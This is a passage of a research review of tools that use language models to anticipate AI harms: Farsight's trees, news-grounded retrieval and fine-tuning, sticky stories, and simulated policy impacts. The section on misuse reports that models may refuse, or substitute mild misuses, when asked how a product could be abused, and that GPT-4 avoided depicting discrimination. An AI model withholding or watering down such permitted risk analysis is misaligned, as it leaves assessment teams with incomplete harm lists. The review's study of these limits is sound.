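Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers classified what they said. Before using a tool, most participants started from what could go wrong with the software, such as an inaccurate summary. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use the software and for what. This shift occurred with all three tools and was strongest with Farsight.

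More people also considered misuse and cascading harms after using either version of Farsight than after using the guide. Cascading harms here include those that follow from other harms and those caused by a system that works as expected. The full version had the strongest effect on cascading harms and indirect stakeholders. Farsight Lite did slightly worse than the guide on indirect stakeholders, which makes sense because it shows only one direct stakeholder per use. The Lite group also had less room to improve, since more of its members considered indirect stakeholders from the start. The groups were small, and the researchers report no significance tests for these shifts.

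In interviews, several participants said they had adopted the tool's order, going from uses to stakeholders to harms, or from intended uses to high-stakes uses to misuses. This habit is useful, but people might have learned it nearly as well from a blank tree with the same layers and labels, which no group in the study received. *Privy* (2025), a tool for privacy risks, comes as a plain template and as a version in which a model adds suggestions to the same steps. Comparing two such versions of Farsight would show how much of the change came from the model's suggestions. The researchers also measured people's unaided work only once, right after they had used the tool, so it is unclear whether the habit lasted.

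### Raters who could not agree

Seven raters scored the harms for likelihood and severity from 1 to 4, with three raters per harm. None of the tools significantly changed the average scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that people found more harms of the same quality, but the ratings are too noisy to support a strong conclusion about quality.

The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

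$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Suppose two raters each call 80% of harms severe. If they assigned those ratings at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If they agree on 71%, kappa is 0.03 / 0.32, or about 0.09.

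On a four-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 4 is worse than one between 3 and 4. The researchers therefore used a weighted kappa, which squares the gap between the two scores:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the raters}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

Agreement between raters averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. (A chart caption in the same paper gives 0.11 and 0.10, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.) This means the raters' squared disagreements were only about a tenth smaller than if they had scored at random. On severity, seven of the 21 pairs of raters agreed less than they would have by chance.

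Averaging three scores removes some of the noise. If the correlation $r$ between two raters is roughly 0.14, the standard formula for the reliability of a three-rater average, $3r/(1+2r)$, gives 0.33. The same formula gives 0.23 for severity. On that estimate, at least two thirds of the variation between harms' scores comes from who happened to rate them. A tool could have made people's harms noticeably better or worse without a visible change in these averages.

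Four of the seven raters were authors of the paper. The rating sheets didn't show which tool a participant had used, but they did show the application, so anyone who knew the study's design could tell that the email harms were written before participants used the tool and the article harms afterwards. The harms PaLM 2 wrote are also fairly easy to recognise from their stock phrases. There is no sign that this affected the scores, which showed no benefit from Farsight anyway, but independent raters would have been better.

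Some of the disagreement between raters may reflect differences in what they know. One participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this at 1, 4 and 3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters who gave the higher scores may have known more about how journalists use such tools. Ideally, the researchers would have recruited experts in each field and people from the groups at risk. If the researchers are right, averaging hides useful information, because the harm to the journalist gets the same score as one that every rater considers moderately likely. A team that collects ratings should keep the individual scores and ask raters who gave high ones for their reasons.

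Raters agreed more in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, where five of them scored the risks, benefits and remedies that teams had listed. Their overall agreement on a different measure, Kendall's W, was 0.71, which for five raters corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.64 between pairs. The applications and questions were also different, so it is unclear why these raters agreed more.

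### Later ways of branching

Farsight's tree ends at the first harm, so readers must work out any further consequences themselves. The reason may be practical, since adding three consequences to each of the toxicity classifier's 90 harms would produce 270 more boxes. The Futures Wheel, an older brainstorming method, does trace further consequences. A group writes a development in the middle of a page, asks what would happen next, and repeats the question for each answer until it has three rings of consequences.

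*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* gave some teams GPT-4.1 to help them fill in such wheels. The researchers had the impression, which they didn't back with counts, that the risks people came up with themselves were more systemic and longer-term, while the model's mostly concerned what the AI system could or couldn't do. The model's prompt may partly explain this, because it called for very short risk descriptions from fixed categories. Even so, adding rings won't necessarily produce more systemic or longer-term harms if a model fills them all in.

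*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) branches from one stakeholder to the next. It begins with a few roles, such as developers, users and regulators. A model plays each role and names other people who affect the system or are affected by it. Software merges near-duplicates, the model plays the new roles, and the cycle repeats until no new roles appear or it reaches a set limit. With the hospital ranking, a recruiter might name a nurses' union, and the union might name agency nurses who get the shifts nobody else wants. The model then writes risks from each role's point of view and passes them along a network of roles, so that one role can build on another's risks. This method gives the model several chances to find a stakeholder it missed, but it can't add a missing use because the use is fixed at the start.

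Zhou and colleagues argue that tools such as Farsight and AHA! act like a single expert and tend to return plausible but generic risks. To test this, they used a stand-in for such tools, a single prompt that asked a model for an expert's ranked list. The stand-in had no separate layer of uses, no quota for misuse and nobody to edit the results, so its lower scores are weak evidence about Farsight itself.

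They also compared the generated risks for a companion chatbot with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had thought of in workshops. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks (44%) matched any that the models had generated, by any method. Some of the other 136 may have been trivial, and the practitioners surely missed risks too, but branching had clearly not found every risk that mattered.

### Getting a model to describe misuse

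PaLM 2 wrote misuse branches for Farsight, and Wang and colleagues report no refusals. Newer models might refuse, because companies train them to decline harmful requests, and asking how scammers could use a product can look like a harmful request. No study seems to have directly measured how often current models decline to describe misuse for this purpose.

If the model refused to write the two misuses, the tree would also lose the ten stakeholders below them, and readers could still mistake the remaining 20 harms for a full list. An outright refusal is at least easy to notice. It is harder to notice when a model replaces a serious misuse with a mild one, such as a student cheating on homework. A team could check for this by running the same description through several models and comparing the misuse branches with cases in an incident database.

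Planning rarely requires details that a model has good reason to withhold. It is usually enough to say who would misuse the system, what they would want and who would suffer. *Privy* has the model name the "exploiters" of each unintended use, which also avoids Farsight's mistake of listing a scammer's profits as a harm to the scammer. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024), which screens requests to chatbots, has a model imagine that the chatbot complied and list who would be harmed or helped, by what action and how likely each effect is. The model can describe the consequences of a harmful answer without writing it. This framing might reduce refusals in planning tools too, but that would need testing.

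Readers also disagree about misuse branches. Farsight sometimes generated a scenario in which scammers used the maths tutor to explain complex investment schemes to potential victims. Some participants found this relevant and others thought it unrealistic, though a few defended far-fetched ideas because they led to better ones. Another participant was glad to know about the possible misuses but felt anxious and disappointed because she could do little to stop them. Farsight offered no remedies at the time, but the researchers later added links to safety resources that appear when a developer exports the tree.

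## Steering generation with news reports and past incidents

Grids and trees control which questions a model answers, but its answers still depend on what its general training made likely. Developers can ground those answers in outside material, such as news reports or records of past incidents, through retrieval or fine-tuning.

With retrieval, software searches a collection for records that resemble the planned system and adds them to the prompt. For the hospital ranking, it might find a report about résumé software that marked down women, and the model could then describe how the same fault would affect nurses returning from maternity leave. With fine-tuning, developers train the model further on records of past harms. This changes the numbers the model uses to calculate word probabilities, so developers no longer need to include records in the prompt.

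Retrieval steers the output towards a few specific cases, which a reader can check, and it can use a new record as soon as someone adds it. Fine-tuning changes the whole range of harms that a model tends to produce, including how often each kind appears, but a reader can't trace an answer to a record, and the model learns about later events only through more training.

### Retrieving past harms

*BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) presents a website that collects harms discussed in articles from four technology magazines and generates hardly any of its own. A small classifier first discards articles with unpromising titles. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then checks whether each remaining article discusses an undesirable consequence, and if so writes a short summary and files it under one of ten aspects of life, such as health or politics. Of 42,405 articles on social media, voice assistants and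 virtual reality, about 6% passed both filters. Users browse the summaries as cards that link to the original articles.

The researchers checked 50 summaries and judged 42 accurate. One inaccurate summary was of an article about Google's translation feature. The article mentioned that the software might mistranslate people with thick accents, but the model wrote that people would talk to their devices more than to each other. It had replaced a specific harm with a familiar one, so grounding a model in an article doesn't fully prevent it from producing stock worries.

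Nine computer scientists tested BLIP in their own fields. They listed an average of 6.11 harms from memory, found 3.88 more by searching online and then added 7.00 with BLIP. Everyone used BLIP last, after listing the obvious harms, which makes the result more impressive. But participants could take harms straight from the cards, and they spent longer with BLIP than on either earlier task. Nobody used an ordinary language model for comparison, so the study shows that a catalogue helps but not that it beats ungrounded generation.

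BLIP added the largest share of harms in virtual reality, the field with the fewest articles (278, compared with 1,498 for social media). Pang and colleagues suggest that social media researchers already knew most of the harms in their field. Three people per field is weak evidence, but it makes sense that a catalogue would help most in fields where people know little about the harms.

In a second study, six researchers looked for harms relevant to their current projects and bookmarked an average of 7.67 articles in about 13 minutes. An article about voice assistants that stifle creativity by over-personalising led one researcher, who worked on models that combine images and text, to reconsider a feature that adapted the team's model to users' preferences. Old cases can therefore suggest harms for a different technology if someone notices the resemblance.

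*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) does more of that work for the user by drafting a risk report for an AI model from 649 cases in the AI Incident Database and 2,672 model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models. The researchers began with about 461,000 cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were copies of another card's. If the researchers had kept the copies, a search could easily have returned the same paragraph repeatedly.

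RiskRAG takes a description of the model and works in five steps:

1. It finds the model cards and incidents whose embeddings are closest to the description's.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrites the risks in these records in a standard form and labels those that come from real incidents.
3. ExploreGen proposes uses for the model, and RiskRAG matches the risks to four of the likeliest.
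4. GPT-4o extracts remedies from the model cards and attaches them to the risks.
5. RiskRAG ranks the risks by how many uses they affect and whether they have already led to an incident.

In a study of 50 developers who had to argue for using a model in hiring, 74% preferred RiskRAG's report to an ordinary model card. In a larger study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for a media task, and the report led to better arguments and more cautious choices. But the report also had a clearer layout, example uses and remedies, so the studies don't show how much the retrieved records contributed.

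The ranking rule reasonably moves a harm up the list when there has been a past incident, since the incident proves that the harm can happen. The drawback is that a severe harm from a new kind of system starts lower only because it has no past incident.

### Fine-tuning on news reports

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Supporting Anticipatory Governance using LLMs*, tested whether fine-tuning on the news changes which harms a model describes. They built their training data as follows:

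1. They searched Google News for 40 AI-related keywords and kept 91,930 English-language articles, published between January 2020 and June 2023 on 266 news domains in 30 countries.
2. GPT-3.5 extracted the negative impacts that each article explicitly mentioned. Only 17,590 articles (19%) mentioned any.
3. The researchers grouped similar impacts and used software that scores emotional tone to discard groups that didn't sound negative. This left 37,689 impacts.
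4. Other software sorted these into ten topics, which the researchers named by hand.
5. GPT-3.5 described the technology in each article without mentioning its drawbacks, and the researchers paired this description with each of the article's impacts.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, on 32,035 pairs, and used another 5,140 for validation (checking progress during training) and 514 for testing. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B took about four hours on a rented processor. For comparison, they gave ordinary prompts to GPT-4 and to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version that Mistral-7B's makers had trained to follow instructions. Each of the four models wrote one negative impact for each test description.

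Later in 2024, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos published a shorter account of the same experiment, *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*. It has the same data and results, so it doesn't independently confirm the first paper, but it renames a rating and several categories. For example, "Safety" becomes "Autonomous System Safety", which is clearer because most of that category concerns self-driving cars.

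### Similar quality, with some discards

The researchers rated every output for coherence, structure (the amount of detail), relevance and plausibility. The table gives the percentage of outputs that met each standard. The rows after the first include only outputs that described a negative impact.

| Standard | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
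| Describes a negative impact | 100 | 100 | 85 | 91 |
| Coherence: complete sentence | 100 | 93 | 94 | 96 |
| Coherence: only one impact | 97 | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Structure: enough detail | 21 | 38 | 13 | 17 |
| Very relevant to the stakeholders | 94 | 81 | 86 | 93 |
| Very relevant to what the system does | 75 | 80 | 85 | 88 |
| Very plausible | 99 | 98 | 91 | 96 |

Allaham and Diakopoulos conclude that the fine-tuned Mistral-7B roughly matches GPT-4. That is fair for the outputs that passed the first check, but about one in eleven of the model's outputs failed it. Across all 514 outputs, 87% of Mistral's answers were very plausible negative impacts, compared with 99% of GPT-4's. A team could accept this, since a reader can quickly discard a sentence that describes no harm.

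The plausibility ratings also favor predictable answers. For a brain implant, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B suggested misuse for mind control, which the researchers rated somewhat plausible. GPT-4 suggested that hackers could access a person's thoughts, which they rated very plausible. When nearly every answer gets the top rating, it is hard to tell from the ratings which model would help a team think of new harms.

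Most answers from every model needed more detail. This may be partly because the researchers asked the prompted models for one sentence and capped their answers at 25 tokens.

### A different spread of harms

The models differed more in the kinds of harm they described. This table shows the percentage of impacts in each category, using the later paper's category names. The first column covers all 37,689 impacts from the news, and the second covers the 514 in the test set.

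| Category | All news | Test set | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 44.7 | 42.0 | 26.7 | 25.3 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| Economic impacts | 10.8 | 9.9 | 24.5 | 33.5 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| Privacy | 9.8 | 16.5 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
| Miscellaneous | 8.5 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| Autonomous system safety | 6.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
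| Physical and digital harms | 6.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| AI governance | 4.6 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 3.2 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| AI-generated content | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Security | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

GPT-4 produced nothing on autonomous system safety or AI-generated content, and Mistral-7B-Instruct produced nothing on AI governance or AI-generated content. Both fine-tuned models covered all ten categories.

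The researchers compared the spreads using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all categories are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It was 0.51 for the test set, 0.55 for GPT-4, 0.58 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 0.44 for fine-tuned GPT-3 and 0.50 for fine-tuned Mistral-7B. The coefficient is a poor measure of resemblance to the news because it ignores which categories are large. By this measure, GPT-4 is closer to the test set than fine-tuned GPT-3 is, although the table shows the opposite.

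A better measure is the share of a model's impacts that would have to change category to match the test set. If $p_i$ is the model's share for category $i$ and $q_i$ the test set's, this is

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The figure is about 28% for GPT-4, 27% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 13% for fine-tuned GPT-3 and 10% for fine-tuned Mistral-7B. Training seems to have mattered much more than size, since the two prompted models were about equally far from the news despite their very different sizes, while the two versions of Mistral-7B differed widely.

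The way fine-tuning works explains why. For each training description, the model loses more points the less probable it considered the recorded harm. If $q(h)$ is the share of harm $h$ among the records for a kind of system and $p(h)$ is the model's probability for it, the average loss is

$$L = -\sum_h q(h)\log p(h)$$

This is lowest when $p(h) = q(h)$ for every harm. Suppose that 60% of the harms recorded for hiring software are discrimination, 25% are job losses and 15% are breaches of privacy. A model that learns these proportions perfectly will reproduce them when sampled many times at temperature 1. The prompted models were not trained to match the recorded proportions, and produced whichever harm they were most likely to give for the description.

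Scoring well on the quality ratings requires much less knowledge of the world. A small model can write a plausible, relevant sentence, and 32,035 examples are plenty to teach it the format. It can therefore match GPT-4 on these ratings despite having far less of that knowledge, and still reproduce the proportions in the news more closely than GPT-4 does.

GPT-4 would probably have had fewer gaps if the researchers had asked for more than one answer. For driverless cars, GPT-4 named job losses among professional drivers, while the fine-tuned Mistral-7B named accidents caused by less cautious driving. GPT-4 surely had enough information to mention crashes too, so its zero for safety reflects which harm it gave first. Asking for one harm in each category might fill the gaps without fine-tuning, but the researchers didn't try this.

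The governance gap is also less serious than it looks. One of the fine-tuned Mistral-7B's answers in this category was that AI needs a global regulatory framework, which is a common theme in the news but not a description of who is harmed or how. The prompted models may have missed the category partly because their answers stayed closer to the question.

The test set also has problems. Safety makes up 6.3% of all the news impacts but only 1.2% of the test set, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance in a random sample of 514. Each article contributed about two pairs on average. If the researchers didn't keep an article's pairs in the same split, some test descriptions also appeared in training with a different harm, which would have helped the fine-tuned models. Because training and test articles cover the same years, the experiment doesn't test whether a model can predict harms that the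 news hasn't reported yet.

All four models date from 2023 or earlier. Rao and colleagues used the newer GPT-4o, but their user studies compare its reports with model cards, so they don't show whether GPT-4o has the same gaps. Newer models may well favour different harms.

### What the records leave out

Journalists need an event, a source and a reason for readers to care, so they are more likely to report a car crash than a nurse's drop from 18th to 25th in a ranking. The nurse may never find out, and if she does, one missed interview is rarely news. Harms that build up over years are also less likely to be reported. Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge that the news categories don't include alienation and loss of agency, which other researchers have described. In the later paper, Allaham and colleagues add that the fine-tuned models therefore didn't produce these harms either.

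In a hypothetical example, hospital rankings treat 1,000 nurses unfairly and driverless cars injure 20 people. The news covers one in 1,000 of the nurses' cases and half of the injuries. A collection of these reports then contains one story about nurses and ten about cars, although the rankings affected fifty times as many people. A model that learns these proportions accurately will generate ten scenarios about car injuries for every one about unfair rankings.

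The 266 domains span 30 countries, but 64% of the articles come from the United States and India. The search covered only English-language articles and dropped sites that published fewer than 100 of them, which probably excluded many local papers. Pang and colleagues also warn that technology magazines write for tech-savvy readers and may overlook harms to other groups.

Incident databases share much of this skew, because many of their records come from news reports. The AI Incident Database also relies on volunteers to find and enter cases. In March 2024, it held 3,412 reports on 649 incidents, or about five per incident. A tool that searches reports, as Farsight's alert does, can therefore show the same well-covered incident several times. RiskRAG searches incident descriptions instead, so it counts each incident once, but neither method can find a harm that hasn't happened yet.

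Allaham and Diakopoulos applied their method to itself by asking GPT-4 and a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on news for five negative impacts each of using language models to anticipate harm. The answers from GPT-4, which had no such fine-tuning, included the main weakness of training on news, that relying on existing news could lead people to miss new kinds of harm. Mistral-7B's answers included a risk the researchers hadn't considered, that lawmakers might lose influence over decisions. This was only one trial, so it proves little about how the models differ.

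### Correcting a known skew

Ungrounded models are skewed too. In the experiment, GPT-4 wrote about economic harm more than twice as often as the news did, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine its training text to find out why. But a team can count the countries, years and kinds of harm in its own collection and change the mixture. For example, Allaham and colleagues suggest giving environmental impacts more weight in the training set if people agree that these deserve more attention.

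In the invented example, counting the nurse's story 1,000 times and each crash story twice restores the true proportions. In practice, nobody knows what share of unfair rankings reaches the news, because finding out would require an independent count of them. Repeating one story 1,000 times would also teach the model only about that nurse, not the other 999. Weighting works better for a kind of harm that has many varied records but makes up a small share of the total.

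News can also be useful even when it doesn't represent harms accurately. Allaham and colleagues argue that it influences which harms the public considers important, so designers can use it to gauge what people will worry about. This is a good reason to include news, but a team that relied on it alone would prepare mainly for harms that already attract attention.

Other sources can fill some of the gaps. After their first study, Pang and colleagues added twenty years of papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. These papers may describe problems too slow or ordinary for a magazine to cover. Model cards can describe a fault before it hurts anyone, though they mostly cover technical limitations. The hospital could add complaints from job applicants and records from a nurses' union. If a harm appears in none of these sources, weighting them differently won't add it, and the team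 will have to ask nurses directly or generate scenarios with an ungrounded model.

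## Expanding a harm into a story

Most harm descriptions from grids, trees and news collections are one sentence long, and even AHA!'s vignettes end once someone has been harmed. Expansion turns a short description into a story by adding a named person, a setting, a sequence of events and later consequences. Researchers have used these stories to get the attention of people who ignore lists of risks, and to give ordinary readers something to rate.

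### One harm, before and after

Here is an invented illustration. The harm starts as one line:

> The ranking puts a nurse with a foreign degree last, so she gets no interview.

Expanded, it might read:

> Grace Mensah nursed for nine years on a heart ward in Kumasi. In March she applies to a hospital near her new home. The hospital's software can't match her degree to its list, records her as having none and ranks her 214th of 230. The recruiter reads only the top twenty. Grace gets a standard rejection and assumes the hospital wanted local experience. Two other hospitals nearby use the same software, and both turn her down. By autumn she is working nights as a care assistant. Those hours don't count towards her registration as a nurse, and it lapses the following year.

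Grace's name only makes the story easier to care about, but other details are useful. The unmatched degree shows an engineer where to look for the fault. Grace's wrong guess about the rejection explains why the hospital may never receive a complaint. Because two other hospitals use the same software, she is shut out of most local jobs, not just one interview. Each detail is also a new claim that could be false. The software might flag unknown degrees for a recruiter, or the other hospitals might use different software.

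### The sticky-story pipeline

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, tried to reach practitioners who see responsible AI (RAI) as irrelevant to their work. They had spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation, where data scientists mostly ignored the assessment forms. When asked about a project, one data scientist immediately said it raised no RAI concerns. The researchers suspect that news coverage contributes to this view, because people who associate AI harm with race and gender may assume that a project involving neither is safe.

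They responded with "sticky stories", named after *Made to Stick*, a book about memorable ideas. Each story should be concrete, severe, surprising and relevant to the reader's own project, and the stories should differ from one another. In one, David is the only employee who uses his building's accessible lift. Maintenance software detects that the lift gets little use and delays its repairs. The lift breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting and traps him for hours. His account goes viral, and investigators find the same neglect in dozens of buildings.

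The user describes a system, its purpose and a typical use. The rest of the process has eight steps, and GPT-4o does most of the writing:

1. The researchers fix the types of harm in advance, such as unequal access to opportunities.
2. The model lists direct and indirect stakeholders, including surprising ones of both kinds. For a film recommender, these might include producers whose income depends on its choices.
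3. It gives each stakeholder possible demographic attributes, such as age or ethnicity.
4. It writes stories for each combination of harm and stakeholder, much as AHA! fills its grid.
5. It writes new stories, using the first ones as examples of what to avoid.
6. Software groups the stories into ten clusters by meaning and samples from the five smallest.
7. The model makes the stories more concrete and severe. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, checks them and can send each one back up to three times.
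8. The model picks the two most severe stories.

Rewriting and clustering favour unusual stories, and the last two steps favour severe ones. No step checks how likely a story is. An unusual story can still describe a common harm, since the clusters only show what the model rarely writes. But a model told to make a story more severe can easily do so by adding an unlikely disaster.

### A comparison with direct prompting

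Nahar and colleagues compared the pipeline with a single GPT-4o prompt for harm scenarios of about 175 words, the average length of a sticky story. They used 15 applications, such as voice assistants and demand forecasting, and two fairness goals: equal quality of service, and fair allocation of resources and opportunities. Two stories for each application and goal would make 60 per method, but they report 120 per method, or 240 in total, and don't explain the difference.

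| Measure | Sticky stories | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 100% | 2% |
| Severe | 99% | 68% |
| Surprising | 78% | 35% |
| Relevant | 89% | 98% |
| Diversity (distance between titles) | 0.156 | 0.098 |
| Tokens used | 56,665 | 1,232 |
| Time in seconds | 50 | 9 |

GPT-4o made the yes-or-no judgements in the first four rows, using a rubric that three researchers had developed by rating 20 stories themselves. One researcher then rated 30 more stories to check its judgements. Cohen's kappa was 1.00 for concreteness, 0.94 for surprise and 0.84 for relevance, but only 0.48 for severity. In every disagreement about severity, GPT-4o had rated a directly prompted story as severe and the researcher had not, so the real gap in severity is probably wider than the table shows.

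The comparison mainly shows that the pipeline produces the qualities its designers wanted. The researchers describe the direct prompt as asking only for scenarios that illustrate harm. A single prompt that named all five qualities would have been a harder test. Nahar and colleagues say the single prompts they tried gave generic results, but they give no figures. The diversity measure is also weak, because two stories about the same harm can have very different titles. The lower relevance score is a warning sign, since the researchers found some sticky stories too dramatic to relate to. Nobody rated whether the stories were plausible.

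### What practitioners did with the stories

Nahar and colleagues advertised their study as one about machine-learning evaluation to avoid attracting only enthusiasts, and screened 291 responses. They analysed results from 29 people, who worked on their own projects and filled in two fairness sections of a form based on Microsoft's template. Everyone did the first section without stories and the second with two stories, either sticky or directly prompted. The published averages imply that 16 people saw sticky stories and 13 saw directly prompted ones.

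| Average per person | Direct prompting | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed without stories | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The paper's introduction claims that sticky stories led people to spend ten times more time on the task, but by these averages they spent twice as long as the other group. That is still a large difference for two stories of the same length. Some of the difference came from people who asked for more stories, including one participant who worked through five in 31 minutes. People who read directly prompted stories mostly skimmed them, and one asked whether they could copy a story into the form.

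The increase in categories is harder to interpret. The pipeline builds its stories around different types of harm, so a reader who copies a harm from a story can add a category without thinking of anything new. The researchers saw attempts at copying only among people who read directly prompted stories, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they don't report how many of the new harms were already in the stories.

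Both groups read stories, and the two kinds of story differed in concreteness, severity and surprise. The study is therefore good evidence that vivid, tailored stories hold people's attention better than bland ones, but it doesn't show whether a story works better than a surprising harm described in one line.

Despite the recruitment effort, only two participants openly dismissed responsible AI, and five were already advocates. The rest were indifferent, followed company rules or knew little about the subject. Both dismissive participants saw sticky stories. One, who worked on code generation, called a story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", yet it led them to agree that such a system could overfit to English, at the expense of code written by speakers of other languages.

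Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who replied from the sticky group all described changes to their work, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, while none of the other three described a concrete change. People who had done something may have been more likely to reply, so this is weak evidence of a lasting effect.

### Stories with and without a rule

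Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, expanded harms to compare them under different laws. GPT-4 Turbo wrote stories of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, on the effects of generative AI on the news. It then rewrote each story as if Article 50 of the EU AI Act applied, requiring providers and publishers to disclose much AI-generated content.

The harms came from a list of 50 types that Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger had drawn from stories members of the public had written. In early trials, the prompt named only one of ten broad themes, and GPT-4 kept returning to a few harms. Nine of its ten stories about well-being involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. Barnett and colleagues therefore named the specific harm in each prompt, but GPT-4 still failed to produce enough suitable stories for 11 of the 50 types. When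 they asked for physical harm, it wrote about anxiety and paranoia. It also failed to depict discrimination, and the researchers think content moderation may be the reason. Expanding a harm can therefore replace it with a different one, so somebody has to check that the story still contains the original.

After these checks, 117 pairs of stories remained. The researchers recruited 234 US residents and asked each to rate both stories in three pairs on a scale from 1 to 5.

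| Average rating | Original story | With the transparency rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3.66 | 3.27 |
| Magnitude (how many people it could affect) | 3.79 | 3.56 |
| Specificity to vulnerable groups | 3.06 | 2.93 |
| Plausibility | 3.94 | 3.90 |

These ratings measure how people react to GPT-4's account of the law. In one original story, a reader called Mary cannot escape partisan news. In the rewritten version, labels prompt her to look for articles by people with opposing views, and the average severity rating falls from 4.67 to 2.67. GPT-4 wrote that Mary notices the labels and acts on them, but a real reader might ignore them.

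The model can also get the law wrong. In another rewritten story, a journalism graduate called Emily trusts articles labelled "AI-generated" because she knows that people have reviewed them. But the text of Article 50 in the prompt exempts reviewed articles from the labelling duty if someone takes editorial responsibility for them, so a label, if anything, suggests that nobody has reviewed the article. The mistake is easy to miss because it appears as an ordinary detail of Emily's morning.

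Results for individual harms are much less certain than the overall averages. Three pairs with six raters each should give 18 ratings per harm, but the published averages are multiples of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth, which suggests that each harm received only eight to ten ratings. For example, Barnett and colleagues suggest that labels might make media fatigue worse, based on a 0.22 rise in its average severity, which is a total of two points across nine ratings.

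### Predicting how people would rate a story

Asking people to rate every story soon becomes too expensive. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used OpenAI's o3-mini to predict the ratings instead. They revised the prompt, rather than training the model further, until the model's scores matched human ratings of the 234 earlier stories as closely as possible. The final prompt had the model play five judges, including a worried parent, a media manager and a professor. The researchers chose the combination that best matched people's scores.

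For the final test, 109 new people rated 18 stories about political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news, giving about 36 ratings per story. The correlation between the model's scores and the human averages was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility. These figures are imprecise because there were only 18 stories. For plausibility, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. The 18 stories appear to come from the earlier 234. If so, the researchers tuned the prompt partly on the stories they used to test it.

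The model's errors were larger for stories on which people disagreed more. Part of the reason is statistical, because an average of a few conflicting ratings is a noisy target. Agreement among the original raters was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With $n$ raters instead of Farsight's three, and a correlation of $r$ between any two of them, the reliability of their average is

$$R = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

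and even a model that knew the true average could expect a correlation of only about $\sqrt{R}$ with the observed one. If 0.07 is roughly the correlation between raters, this limit is 0.56 for six ratings and 0.85 for 36. On that estimate, o3-mini's 0.79 for severity is close to the best possible score.

Disagreement can also reflect real differences in experience, as it may have for Farsight's raters. If half the raters score a story 1 and half score it 5, a model that predicts the average, 3, matches none of their scores. Barnett and colleagues found no significant differences by gender, race or age, but people who have lost a job to software might still rate a story about unemployment differently from those who haven't.

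The newer models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently rated the stories lower than o3-mini did, but the change in score between original and rewritten versions didn't differ significantly. The changes matter more here than the scores themselves, because the researchers used them to search through combinations of policy measures. For each combination, o3-mini rewrote the stories as if the measures were law, then scored its own versions.

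With this method, gentler writing can lower a story's severity score. In one original story, a journalist called Jenna loses her job to AI and still feels the sting of her redundancy notice. In a rewritten version, set under measures that strengthen the human element in journalism and limit AI in news stories, "the shifting demands of the industry had drawn her away from her old desk", but she still doesn't have her job back. A lower score for this version could come from the softer wording as much as from the measures. The researchers acknowledge that they measure perceived harm reduction and say policymakers would need other methods to measure actual effects.

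### When detail makes a harm seem likelier

A detailed story can never be more probable than the harm it contains. If $H$ is the harm and $D$ is an added detail, then

$$P(H \text{ and } D) = P(H) \times P(D \mid H) \le P(H)$$

People often judge the opposite. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

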